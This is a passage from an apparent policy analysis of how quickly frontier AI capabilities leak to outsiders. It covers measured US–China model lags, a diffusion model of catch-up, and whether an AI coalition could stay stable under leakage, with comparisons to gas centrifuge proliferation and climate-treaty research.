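An earlier example comes from biology. In late 2020 Google's DeepMind used a program called AlphaFold 2 to win a competition for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. About seven months later, a small academic team produced RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. By then DeepMind had described its program's general design, which used attention, the mechanism behind language models, to compare related proteins. But it published the specific architecture and training methods only on 15 July 2021, the day RoseTTAFold's paper appeared.

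The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew that AlphaFold 2's result was possible and had a rough description of the method, so this was not independent rediscovery in the strict sense. They also didn't fully match the result. By Epoch's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 on the competition's proteins and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2. RoseTTAFold may have used about half the compute, but Epoch guesses that AlphaFold 2 was the more efficient program. The undisclosed details probably gave AlphaFold 2 some advantage.

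The project was also tiny compared with language models. RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 chips, or about 43,000 chip-hours. Wani and colleagues estimate 28 million hours for GPT-4o, on a much faster chip. A university can rediscover a method when testing it takes this little compute, but it couldn't have learned how to keep a frontier training run stable this way.

### How much of the lead is secret

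If a few large developers lead because they know things that others don't, rediscovery would threaten their lead. If they lead because they have more chips, it would threaten it much less. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two, using 809 models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and estimated

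$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is a model's score corrected for guessing, and $c_i$ is its training compute. $\delta_t$ is an advantage shared by all models of the same period, $\nu_j$ is an advantage particular to the developer, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual. The estimate of $\beta_c$ is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

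The other advantages can be converted into compute, because an advantage of $\delta$ has the same effect as multiplying compute by

$$M = 10^{\delta/\beta_c}$$

For the last period $\delta$ is 0.692, so $M$ is 7.5, meaning that a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to get the same score. The developer effects vary more. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, while Microsoft and Nvidia, the most efficient companies, used theirs about 61 times as efficiently. Models from the same company also differed, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

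At the frontier, however, compute was the main source of improvement. The table splits the improvement in the best model's score and in the smallest model able to reach a low fixed score of 15 per cent. It uses the same units as the left side of the equation.

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
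| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to compute and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to it. If they are right, a coalition with far more compute than outsiders would keep most of its lead even if the outsiders rediscovered its methods, and secrecy could not make up for a shortage of chips. Secret methods would matter more for training small models cheaply.

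The regression cannot show how methods spread. Shared progress is whatever improved for everyone over time, whether it came from papers, departing staff, distillation or independent invention. If one company keeps a method to itself for four months before everyone else learns it, most of the benefit will count as shared progress, although secrecy gave the company a lead. The developer effects include the use of "teacher models", so a company that trained on a rival's answers would seem to have a secret of its own.

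Compute and know-how are also correlated. The companies with the most chips run the most experiments, and getting a good model out of a very large training run takes skills that few people have. An outsider given the same chips might therefore not get the result that the regression attributes to compute.

The figures are also less certain than they look. The developer effects of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the compute figures for their models are largely third-party estimates. Compute is still the largest source of frontier progress when those estimates are excluded. The coefficient on shared progress is 0.702 for the middle of the three periods, slightly higher than for the last, which would mean that shared progress stopped around mid-2024. Among the 122 models from major developers, shared progress is only about 2.2-fold and could be zero.

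The study also leaves out reasoning models, because it has no data on the compute they use when answering. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten they had, frontier progress depended less on scale. Reasoning models are the kind of breakthrough that a coalition worried about rediscovery would most want to know about.

### The cost of catching up

Epoch AI reaches a similar view of the frontier. It doubts that copied ideas make up for a tenfold gap in compute, partly because the leader can copy the follower's ideas too. Any American company could read about GRPO, for example. Followers also have to test what they copy. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if copying gave them methods that already worked. Even with a complete recipe, a follower would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leader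 would make further progress in that time.

Epoch cites an estimate that a company's market value rises by 2–3 per cent when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent. Epoch says this isn't directly comparable, but it gives little reason to think that spillovers could replace nine-tenths of a company's chips.

The argument that ideas flow both ways depends on both sides leaking. A coalition that published nothing but read everyone else's work would learn more from others than they learned from it. This is a reason for secrecy even if secrecy can't last long.

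An outsider who only wants last year's level has a much easier task. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, the compute needed to reach 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. These are the largest recent figures, but they overstate what an outsider could save. The 50-fold fall is based on Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and retraining the result on 94 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the retraining alone comes to about $10^{21.4}$ operations, which is the study's figure for the whole model. Training the larger model took roughly $7 \times 10^{23}$, nearly six times as much as the 2023 model that Minitron replaced. Nvidia saved compute because it already had the larger model, but somebody starting with nothing would not. The 8,000-fold figure may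 have the same flaw.

The 7.5-fold estimate of shared progress is a safer guide. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19.5 months apart, so if progress continued at the same rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute would reach the leader's level about 22 months later. With the lower estimate for major developers, the lag would be nearly five years. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders, so something else must help them. They may be unusually efficient or gain from distillation. The compute gap between individual models is also smaller than the gap between the companies' total budgets.

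### Gas centrifuges

Outsiders have a longer record of catching up in nuclear technology, especially in building the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* reports that, of twenty countries that acquired centrifuges, fourteen developed them to a level suitable for weapons without foreign assistance. Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a review of Kemp's article, puts the number at thirteen. Where the dates are known, it took 25 months on average to get a basic machine ready for mass production. The early American and British teams took about 15 months, with at most fifteen technical staff and the equipment of a college machine shop. The British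 used hi-fi amplifiers to drive their first machines. Australia took almost six years, but with no more than six people. Kemp estimates that the centrifuges for a small weapons plant, about 5,000 of them, would cost under $10 million in 2012 money.

These centrifuge programmes were only weakly independent. The Soviet Union perfected the basic design in 1953 with captured German and Austrian scientists, who had started from an unsuccessful American design. When the scientists went home in 1956, they took the principles with them. One of them, Gernot Zippe, rebuilt the machine in the United States, and the American government released his reports to the public between 1958 and 1960. Almost all the later programmes worked from those reports. The United States then classified its research and persuaded every Western programme to do the same, but this came too late, and within a decade nine countries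 had working centrifuges.

Others put more weight on outside help. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* claims that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on foreign suppliers. Kemp replies that many black-market customers had programmes before they received help, and that A. Q. Khan's stolen drawings may have slowed Pakistan down, because they were incomplete and described a machine that was harder to build. That casts doubt on whether the theft saved Pakistan several years, as the dates seem to suggest. Both can be right, since a country that can build a simple centrifuge may still prefer to buy a better one. Kemp's sample consists of countries that succeeded, so it can't show how often countries fail. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that running a research programme remains hard, and that their own institutions held back Libya and possibly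 Iraq.

The comparison with AI fails because frontier training takes far more money and is harder to hide. A few dozen people and a small factory can make centrifuges, and the parts of a simple one are too ordinary to control. A frontier training run takes hundreds of millions of dollars and chips that an exporter can withhold. Centrifuge plants are also easy to hide. The Soviet Union kept its plants secret for some 34 years. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a city and gives off a corresponding amount of heat.

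The standard an outsider must reach also keeps rising in AI, unlike in nuclear weapons. The technology needed for a bomb has stayed the same while countries' abilities have grown, as Kemp put it in the article quoted by Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). A 1960s centrifuge still makes uranium for a working bomb, but an AI model from 2023 does not match one from 2026. The comparison therefore fits better for uses with a fixed standard. An outside government that wants a model to translate its documents or tutor its schoolchildren needs to reach that level only once, and doing so gets cheaper every year. But if it wants to find the flaws in its own software before attackers do, it needs a model as good as theirs, and they will keep getting better ones.

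## How long a lead lasts

Outsiders can distil, steal, hire and rediscover at the same time, so the simplest way to judge their combined gain is to measure how far behind they are. Estimates from 2026 range from under two months to about eight months. Analysts disagree partly because they use different tests and partly because "behind" can mean three different things.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

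Suppose the leader's best model scores 150 on an index of capability, an outsider's scores 136, and both improve by 2 points a month. The capability gap is 14 points. The lag is seven months, because the leader was at 136 seven months ago. The catch-up time is how long the outsider would take to reach 150 if the leader stopped today. If the outsider kept up its pace, this would also take seven months. But some of its progress may come from copying the leader, and a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy. If copying accounts for three quarters of the outsider's progress, catching up takes about 13 months, according to a formula derived below.

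A coalition's gap is how much better its members' models are than an outsider's today. The lag is roughly how long an outsider has to wait for a model as good as the members' current one. The catch-up time is how long the members could pause, for example to test a dangerous model, before the outsider matched them.

### Measured lags

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and gives more credit for success on harder ones, estimating each benchmark's difficulty from the results. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

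In a later count by Epoch AI, the best open-weight models since January 2026 have been four months behind closed ones on average, and 8 points lower on the index. Epoch compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so the gap in points suggests a longer lag than four months.

Leading models improve in jumps, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Z.AI's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 in April 2026, just under the 150 that GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. If it had scored one point higher, the earliest model to have matched it would have been Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would have been less than five months. The margin of error on such scores is several points, so the lag for a single model is only approximate.

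In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost and security. That November it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but still behind the American leaders. In spring 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated the lag at about eight months (CAISI, 2026).

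The method comes from the statistics of school exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. CAISI assumes that model $i$ solves task $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ the task's difficulty, and finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then compares the trend lines of the best American and Chinese models. On CAISI's scale, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. This means that on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

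Two months later, Z.AI released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about level in cyber skills with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

| Who measured | Follower | Lag in months | Test |
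|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 (range 4–14) | Epoch's index |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, since January 2026 | 4 | Epoch's index |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 | 16 benchmarks in five fields |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 overall, 4 in cyber skills | Similar set of benchmarks |
| UK AISI | Followers in July 2026 | 4–7 | Cyber tasks |

### Why benchmarks can flatter followers

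Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, illustrates how much the choice of test matters. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks then warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race. He noted that a Chinese model had taken first place on the Frontend Code Arena, an evaluation platform, for the first time. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results.

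The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, objects that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cyber skills or advanced mathematics. K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary calculation of Epoch's index, or about six months when scaling01 compared trend lines instead of individual models.

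DeepSeek's choice of tests made a similar difference. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its own list of tests before seeing any results, and found a lag of about eight months. DeepSeek itself estimated in its technical paper that V4 was three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

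Such differences arise partly because many benchmarks have become so easy that good models score almost as well as better ones. In CAISI's tests, V4 got 97 per cent on a mathematics competition and GPT-5.5 got 100. On PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 got 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 78. PortBench is also private, so developers cannot train their models on its problems or on close imitations of them.

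Outsiders can't check a private test either, and CAISI belongs to the department that runs American export controls. But CAISI took reasonable precautions. It ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on a public science test.

Benchmark scores also leave out the cost of an answer. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and scaling01 believes it is larger than Opus 4.8 and needs more reasoning to get the same results. If so, a country with few chips could serve fewer people with K3 than with Opus 4.8. The leaders' models are not always cheaper to use, however. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

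K3 was much further behind the frontier in cyber skills than its general scores suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate how many months of lead these differences represent.

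### Models that outsiders never see

Public comparisons can only include models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Counting from February would add six weeks to the lag of any developer that matches it. Scaling01 thinks American companies' longer safety testing could add about another month. Followers also have unreleased models, so only the difference between the leader's and the follower's release delays matters. But some American models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, may never come out.

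A lag also doesn't depend on how good the leader's newest model is. K3's score fell between those of two American models from February and March, so its lag was about five months. The lag would have been the same if Mythos Preview had scored 200 on Epoch's index instead of the 161 that scaling01 estimates, but the gap in scores would have been much larger, and K3's successors would have needed far longer to close it.

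Scaling01 also suspected in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished stronger models, and that nobody would talk of China catching up if the companies released them. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch scored at 167, more than 11 points above K3's preliminary score. That lead was about twice the gap between K3 and Mythos Preview in July.

### When a follower publishes its weights

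Most countries have no developer that could get within eight months of the frontier. But once Moonshot published K3's weights, any country with enough chips to run the model was no further behind than Moonshot.

To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on rented servers, without using Z.AI's service. Any government could do the same.

An open-weight release therefore gives outsiders access to capability up to the level of the released model. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. A coalition of American allies could have denied outsiders this ability altogether before July, but afterwards could deny them only a more reliable version.

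A country that relies on open weights needs developers to keep publishing them. Alibaba already offers some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an API. If other Chinese developers did the same, Sweden's lag would depend on whether they would sell Sweden access, or on how fast Sweden could build its own model.

### How fast other industries leak

For the standard study of industrial leaks, *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American companies how soon rivals found out about their work. On average, rivals knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year. They learned from staff who changed jobs, from shared suppliers and customers, from patents, and by taking products apart.

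Copying a product took longer than learning its details. In a 1981 study of 48 new products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitators took about 70 per cent as long as the innovators and spent about 65 per cent as much. Followers in AI match a leading model's scores in four to eight months, which is less time than Mansfield's companies typically took to learn the details of a rival's product. His figures are rough because they average what managers remembered, but they suggest that a one-year lead would be unusually long in AI and ordinary in other industries.

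### A model of diffusion

To say how long a lead would last if the leader sped up, slowed down or plugged its leaks, one needs a model of how followers progress. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower has two sources of progress, its own research and the leader's. With $F$ for the leader's capability and $F_B$ for the follower's, the simplest version is

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a + \delta G, \qquad G = F - F_B$$

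where $a$ is the progress per month from the follower's own research, $G$ is the gap, and $\delta$ is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan calls this second source diffusion. It covers everything that flows from the leader, so distillation is only part of it. In Gan's full version, $a$ grows as the follower gets more compute and better models to help with research.

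If the leader moves at a constant speed $v$, the gap changes by

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = v - a - \delta G$$

When the gap is wide, the follower has a lot to learn from the leader and moves faster than it. When the gap is narrow, there is little to learn and the leader pulls away. The gap therefore settles where the right-hand side is zero, at $G^* = (v-a)/\delta$. The leader takes $G^*/v$ months to cover that distance, so the steady lag is

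$$L^* = \frac{1 - a/v}{\delta}$$

Gan uses a value of 0.106 a month for $\delta$. A follower that did no research of its own would then settle about 9.4 months ($1/0.106$) behind the leader, however fast the leader went. In the example at the start of this section, the leader gains 2 points a month. If the follower's own research contributes 0.5 points a month, the steady gap is about 14 points and the lag about seven months. If the leader doubled its speed to 4 points a month, the gap would widen to 33 points, but the follower would still reach each level only 8.3 months after the leader.

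If the leader pauses, $v$ is zero and the gap starts to close. With no research by the follower, it shrinks by the same fraction every month and halves every

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\delta} \approx 6.5 \text{ months}$$

After a year, 28 per cent of it would remain. A follower that also does its own research eventually closes the gap completely, after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

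months, where $G_0$ is the gap when the leader stops. This is the formula behind the 13 months in the example.

Gan chose the value of $\delta$, rather than measuring it, so that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a paused leader. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. The same calculation implies that the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion, which Gan labels "model implied, not directly measured". With a lag of four months, the simple formula gives 94 per cent, and with eight months it gives 58 per cent. These percentages are not evidence of how much Chinese developers learn from American ones.

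Measured lags can't settle the question either, because many combinations of research and diffusion produce the same lag. Each of the three followers below is seven months behind a steadily advancing leader.

| Share of progress from own research | Fraction of the gap closed each month by diffusion | Months to catch up if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.107 | 12.9 |
| 50% | 0.071 | 9.7 |
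| 75% | 0.036 | 8.1 |

A coalition therefore can't judge from the lag alone how long it could safely pause. Compute matters at least as much. In Gan's full model, a follower six months behind with little compute takes 12 months to catch a paused leader, while one with as much compute as the leader and no help from diffusion takes only 4.4. Even if both sides paused and the capability gap stayed the same, the time the follower would need to catch up would fall from 12 months to 5.7 over two years as it acquired more chips.

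Better secrecy would lengthen the lead, but slowly. Halving $\delta$ in the example doubles the steady lag from seven months to 14, but the lag takes 13 months to grow halfway to its new length. If the leader paused immediately, the benefit would be much smaller. Gan finds that halving diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter instead, as chip controls might, extends it to 13.5.

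One weakness of the equation is that it treats $\delta$ as constant, although developers can tighten their defences and followers can get better at learning. The longest lag Epoch measured, 14 months, is more than the equation allows in a steady state with Gan's value of $\delta$. Followers must have been learning more slowly at that time, or still building up the ability to learn.

### What a few months mean in capability

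A common way to express capability is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. According to scaling01, time horizons for software tasks double roughly every four months. A follower that is $L$ months behind then has a horizon smaller than the leader's by a factor of

$$2^{L/4}$$

This ratio is 2 for a lag of four months, about 3.4 for seven months and 4 for eight months. With a seven-month lag, if the leader's model could do 16 hours of work, the follower's could do a little under five.

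These factors are sensitive to the doubling time. If horizons doubled every three months, a seven-month lead would mean horizons 5 times as long, and if they doubled every six months, 2.2 times as long. The trend also comes from software tasks, and a lead in translation or customer service may be a much smaller advantage.

### Whether the lead will grow or shrink

Whether a follower with a small budget eventually catches up may depend on what people want from the models. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a leader whose compute spending grows exponentially with a developer whose spending stays constant. Both benefit as chips and algorithms improve. They prove that the gap eventually disappears on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of tasks solved, but usually persists on measures without one.

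Chess programs are an example of convergence. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program is no use to someone who only wants to beat people, though a larger computer still helps against other programs. Time horizons, by contrast, have no ceiling, and the leader's advantage in hours keeps growing.

The same seven-month lag can produce both results. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a model has the same small chance of failing at each. A model with a horizon of $h$ hours then completes an $n$-hour task with probability $2^{-n/h}$.

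| | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 16 hours | 4.8 hours | 96% | 86% |
| A year later | 128 hours | 38 hours | 99.5% | 98.2% |

The follower's disadvantage on one-hour tasks falls from 9 percentage points to about 1, even as the gap between the lengths of task that the leader and follower can manage grows from 11 hours to 90. An outsider whose needs stayed fixed would soon hardly notice that it was behind.

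Fogelson and colleagues add that the gap can grow for a long time before it shrinks, even on a measure with an upper limit. Convergence also doesn't help followers when only the best model wins, as in a contest between hackers and defenders. The argument also assumes that better algorithms reach everyone. A coalition that kept its progress secret would slow followers down, but they would still catch up eventually if some progress remained public.

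Those who expect the lead to widen emphasise AI's growing role in AI research. In Gan's scenario, better models speed up the leader's research. The leader takes about 15 months to get halfway from models that automate coding to models that surpass the best scientists, but only three months to get the rest of the way. A follower three months behind would still be at the halfway point when the leader finished. The scenario assumes this acceleration, which nobody has yet observed, and also assumes that the leader has far more compute. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the American lead may already be widening.

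Whether Chinese models are on course to overtake American ones depends on the index. They do so in late 2027 when scaling01 extends the trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's index. Anthropic's models have gained about 25 points a year on Epoch's index, or 18 without Mythos Preview, while Z.AI's have gained 16 and Moonshot's 14. Epoch's index is the better guide to general capability because it accounts for how hard each test is, but a few new models could change any of these trends.

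Scaling01 forecasts from trend lines that Moonshot will match Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026 and Z.AI about a week later. Even if both arrive on time, the lag will have grown from five months for K3 to almost nine, counted from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. Z.AI has already missed its November date for GLM-5.5, which makes a later arrival more likely.

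## What membership is worth when capability leaks

A country that stays outside a coalition may have a model as good as the members' current one within about seven months. Whether it would gain by joining depends on what having that model earlier is worth to it and what membership costs. The example of twenty identical countries shows how much the earlier access must be worth to justify joining.

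In that example, a country that contributes, for instance by testing carefully, gives up 3.5, and each of the twenty countries gains 1. If members get nothing that outsiders lack, only four countries contribute, which fits what Hoel and de Zeeuw (2007) call the "rather grim conclusion" of the theory.

### How much leakage a coalition can survive

Suppose the coalition also gives its members the use of its models, worth $g$ to each member. Outsiders still get a share $\lambda$ of that value, called the leak share, by distilling the models, stealing them, hiring the people who built them, rediscovering the methods or downloading something equivalent.

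In a coalition of $n$ countries, a member keeps $n - 3.5 + g$. If it leaves, the others still contribute as long as at least four remain, so it gets $n - 1 + \lambda g$. Staying is at least as good when

$$n - 3.5 + g \;\ge\; n - 1 + \lambda g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (1-\lambda)\,g \ge 2.5$$

The size of the coalition cancels out, so the condition is the same for five members as for twenty. If $g$ is 4, the coalition is stable when $\lambda$ is at most 0.375. All twenty countries join at 0.37, but at 0.38 the stable group is back to four, and the benefit from their contributions falls from 330 to 66.

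A more valuable model can make up for leakage, but the required $g$ rises steeply as the leak share grows. $g$ has to be at least 3.6 for a leak share of 0.3, 7.6 for 0.67, and 25 for 0.9.

### From months of delay to a leak share

A lag in months can be turned into a leak share if one knows how fast a model loses its value. Suppose that the value of having it in any given month halves every $h$ months, as better models replace it. An outsider that gets an equivalent model $L$ months late misses the first $L$ months and enjoys the rest. Its share of the total is

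$$\lambda = \frac{\int_L^\infty 2^{-t/h}\,dt}{\int_0^\infty 2^{-t/h}\,dt} = 0.5^{L/h}$$

Epoch measured lags of four to 14 months for Chinese developers, with an average of seven. The half-lives in this table are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| Lag | Value halves every 4 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 7 months | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
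| 14 months | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

With $g$ at 4, only the leak shares of 0.30 and 0.09 are low enough for the coalition to hold. In general, the lag has to be at least 1.4 times the half-life. If models lose half their value in a year, the lag has to be at least 17 months, which is longer than any lag Epoch measured.

Faster progress helps a coalition keep its members, provided that outsiders' lag stays the same, because each month of lag then leaves them further behind. When progress is slow, last year's model is nearly as good as this year's, so members lose less by leaving.

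### Relaxing the assumptions

Membership drops suddenly from twenty to four only because the countries are identical. If they valued access differently, at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 10, 16 would stay if nothing leaked, 13 if the leak share were 0.3, and 5 if it were 0.67. Membership would shrink gradually as leakage rose, starting with the countries that have the least use for the models.

Countries also differ in how much of the leak they can use. A country with good researchers and plenty of chips gets the most out of leaked methods, so it has more reason to stay out, although the coalition would gain most from its membership.

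The example also assumes that everyone knows $g$, but countries would have to commit money years before the models exist. If $g$ is equally likely to be 2 or 6 and the leak share is 0.3, a country that cares only about the average expects an exclusive benefit of 2.8 and joins. But if $g$ turns out to be 2, the exclusive benefit is only 1.4 and everyone wants to leave. Leicht's idea that members hand over most of their contribution at the start would hold the coalition together in that case, but it would also make cautious governments less willing to sign.

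Finally, value may not fade smoothly. A government that wants a model to translate its documents can use the same one for ten years. If it gets that model seven months late, it loses about 6 per cent of the benefit, so the leak share is 0.94 and exclusion gives it almost no reason to join. Other capabilities, at the opposite extreme, are worthless if they arrive late, and these need separate treatment.

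### Treaties tied to shared research

Economists have studied a similar bargain since the 1990s, with clean technology in place of AI models. In *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1995) start from a climate treaty that would benefit every country but is unstable, because each country does better if only the others cut emissions. They show that the treaty can become stable if countries have to sign it to take part in a research agreement. The model has one firm in each country, all selling in the same world market, and research makes a firm both cheaper and cleaner to run. A country that leaves the treaty saves the cost of cutting emissions, but its firm falls behind its competitors.

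In this model, outsiders learn nothing from other countries' research, as El-Sayed and Rubio (2014) point out in *Sharing R&D Investments in Cleaner Technologies to Mitigate Climate Change*, so the model does not show how much leakage such a treaty can survive. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, accordingly limit their claim to cases in which little of the innovation spills over to countries that have not signed.

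They also find a reason for members to turn applicants away. A firm with better technology has an advantage only over firms without it, so the advantage shrinks with each country that joins. The gains from adding another research partner diminish too. Beyond a certain size, existing members do better by refusing new ones. Some countries then stay out by choice, while others want to join and cannot. A coalition selling AI services to the rest of the world would have the same incentive to refuse applicants.

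El-Sayed and Rubio put leakage into the model. A country's effective research is

$$y_i = x_i + \gamma \sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

where $x_i$ is what it spends itself and $\gamma$ is the share of everyone else's research that reaches it. Members of the agreement share everything, so $\gamma$ is 1 for research by fellow members. For outsiders it lies between 0 and 1 and plays the same part as $\lambda$. Members also choose their research spending together, to minimise their combined costs. With ten countries, the stable agreement has the following size.

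| Share of research that reaches outsiders | Members |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | 6 |
| 0.05 to 0.24 | 5 |
| 0.24 to 0.48 | 4 |
| Above 0.48 | 3 |

In El-Sayed and Rubio's model, less leakage means more members, but never more than six, even if a hundred countries share the problem. In the twenty-country example, a large enough exclusive benefit brings everyone in. The results differ because clean technology in El-Sayed and Rubio's model is valuable mainly for lowering global emissions, which benefits outsiders however well the members guard their patents. An AI model is directly useful to its owner, so an AI coalition has more to withhold.

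In one of their numerical examples, small agreements achieve little. With a leak of 0.25, four of the ten countries join, and each saves about 4 per cent of what it would save if all ten cooperated fully. The six outsiders save about 9 per cent each without paying for the members' research. With a leak of 0.025, six countries join and save 13 per cent each, while the outsiders save 26 per cent each.

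They then drop the joint spending decisions and ask members only to share their results. All ten countries join, whatever the leakage. Each spends only a tenth of what it would if all ten decided jointly, so a country that left would save too little to make up for the resulting rise in emissions. But this agreement achieves less than 19 per cent of the possible savings, and less than 2 per cent with a hundred countries. In the example with a leak of 0.025, it produces almost exactly as much in total as the demanding agreement among six.

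The evidence from larger simulations is mixed. El-Sayed and Rubio's review lists three studies in which adding technology to a climate treaty, or replacing its emission targets with technology, increased participation. It also cites work by Nagashima and Dellink in which spillovers did little to make agreements more successful.

### Whether members would carry out the threat

All of these models assume that a country loses access if it leaves. In *Back to Kyoto?*, Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002) tested whether that is believable. After the United States withdrew in March 2001 from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions, they asked whether the European Union, Japan and Russia could bring it back by refusing to share research unless it rejoined. They used a version of Nordhaus's model of the world economy in which research both speeds up growth and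 makes production cleaner. A parameter $\beta$ sets how much more knowledge members of the research agreement get than outsiders.

When $\beta$ was 0.66 or higher, all four parties did better under the linked deal than in the actual situation. At 0.33 or lower, the United States did not do better, because it would have had to start paying to cut its emissions and already did a great deal of its own research. Once in the deal, though, it would not have wanted to leave at any $\beta$ of 0.2 or more.

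The threat to shut the United States out of the research if it refused to cut emissions was weaker. Over the period to 2050, Buchner and colleagues found no value of $\beta$ at which the other three would all have preferred shutting it out to sharing with it. The three valued American research more than American emission cuts, and gained more from the research agreement than the United States did.

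The figures behind this result are less reliable than the explanation. Over the shorter period to 2010, the threat was credible at $\beta$ of 0.2 and 0.66 but not at 0.1, 0.33, 1 or 1.5. The excluders' payoffs also vary erratically with $\beta$, which suggests trouble with the numerical solution. At $\beta = 1$, shutting the United States out would have cost the EU only about 0.1 per cent of its consumption to 2050, and Japan about 0.6 per cent.

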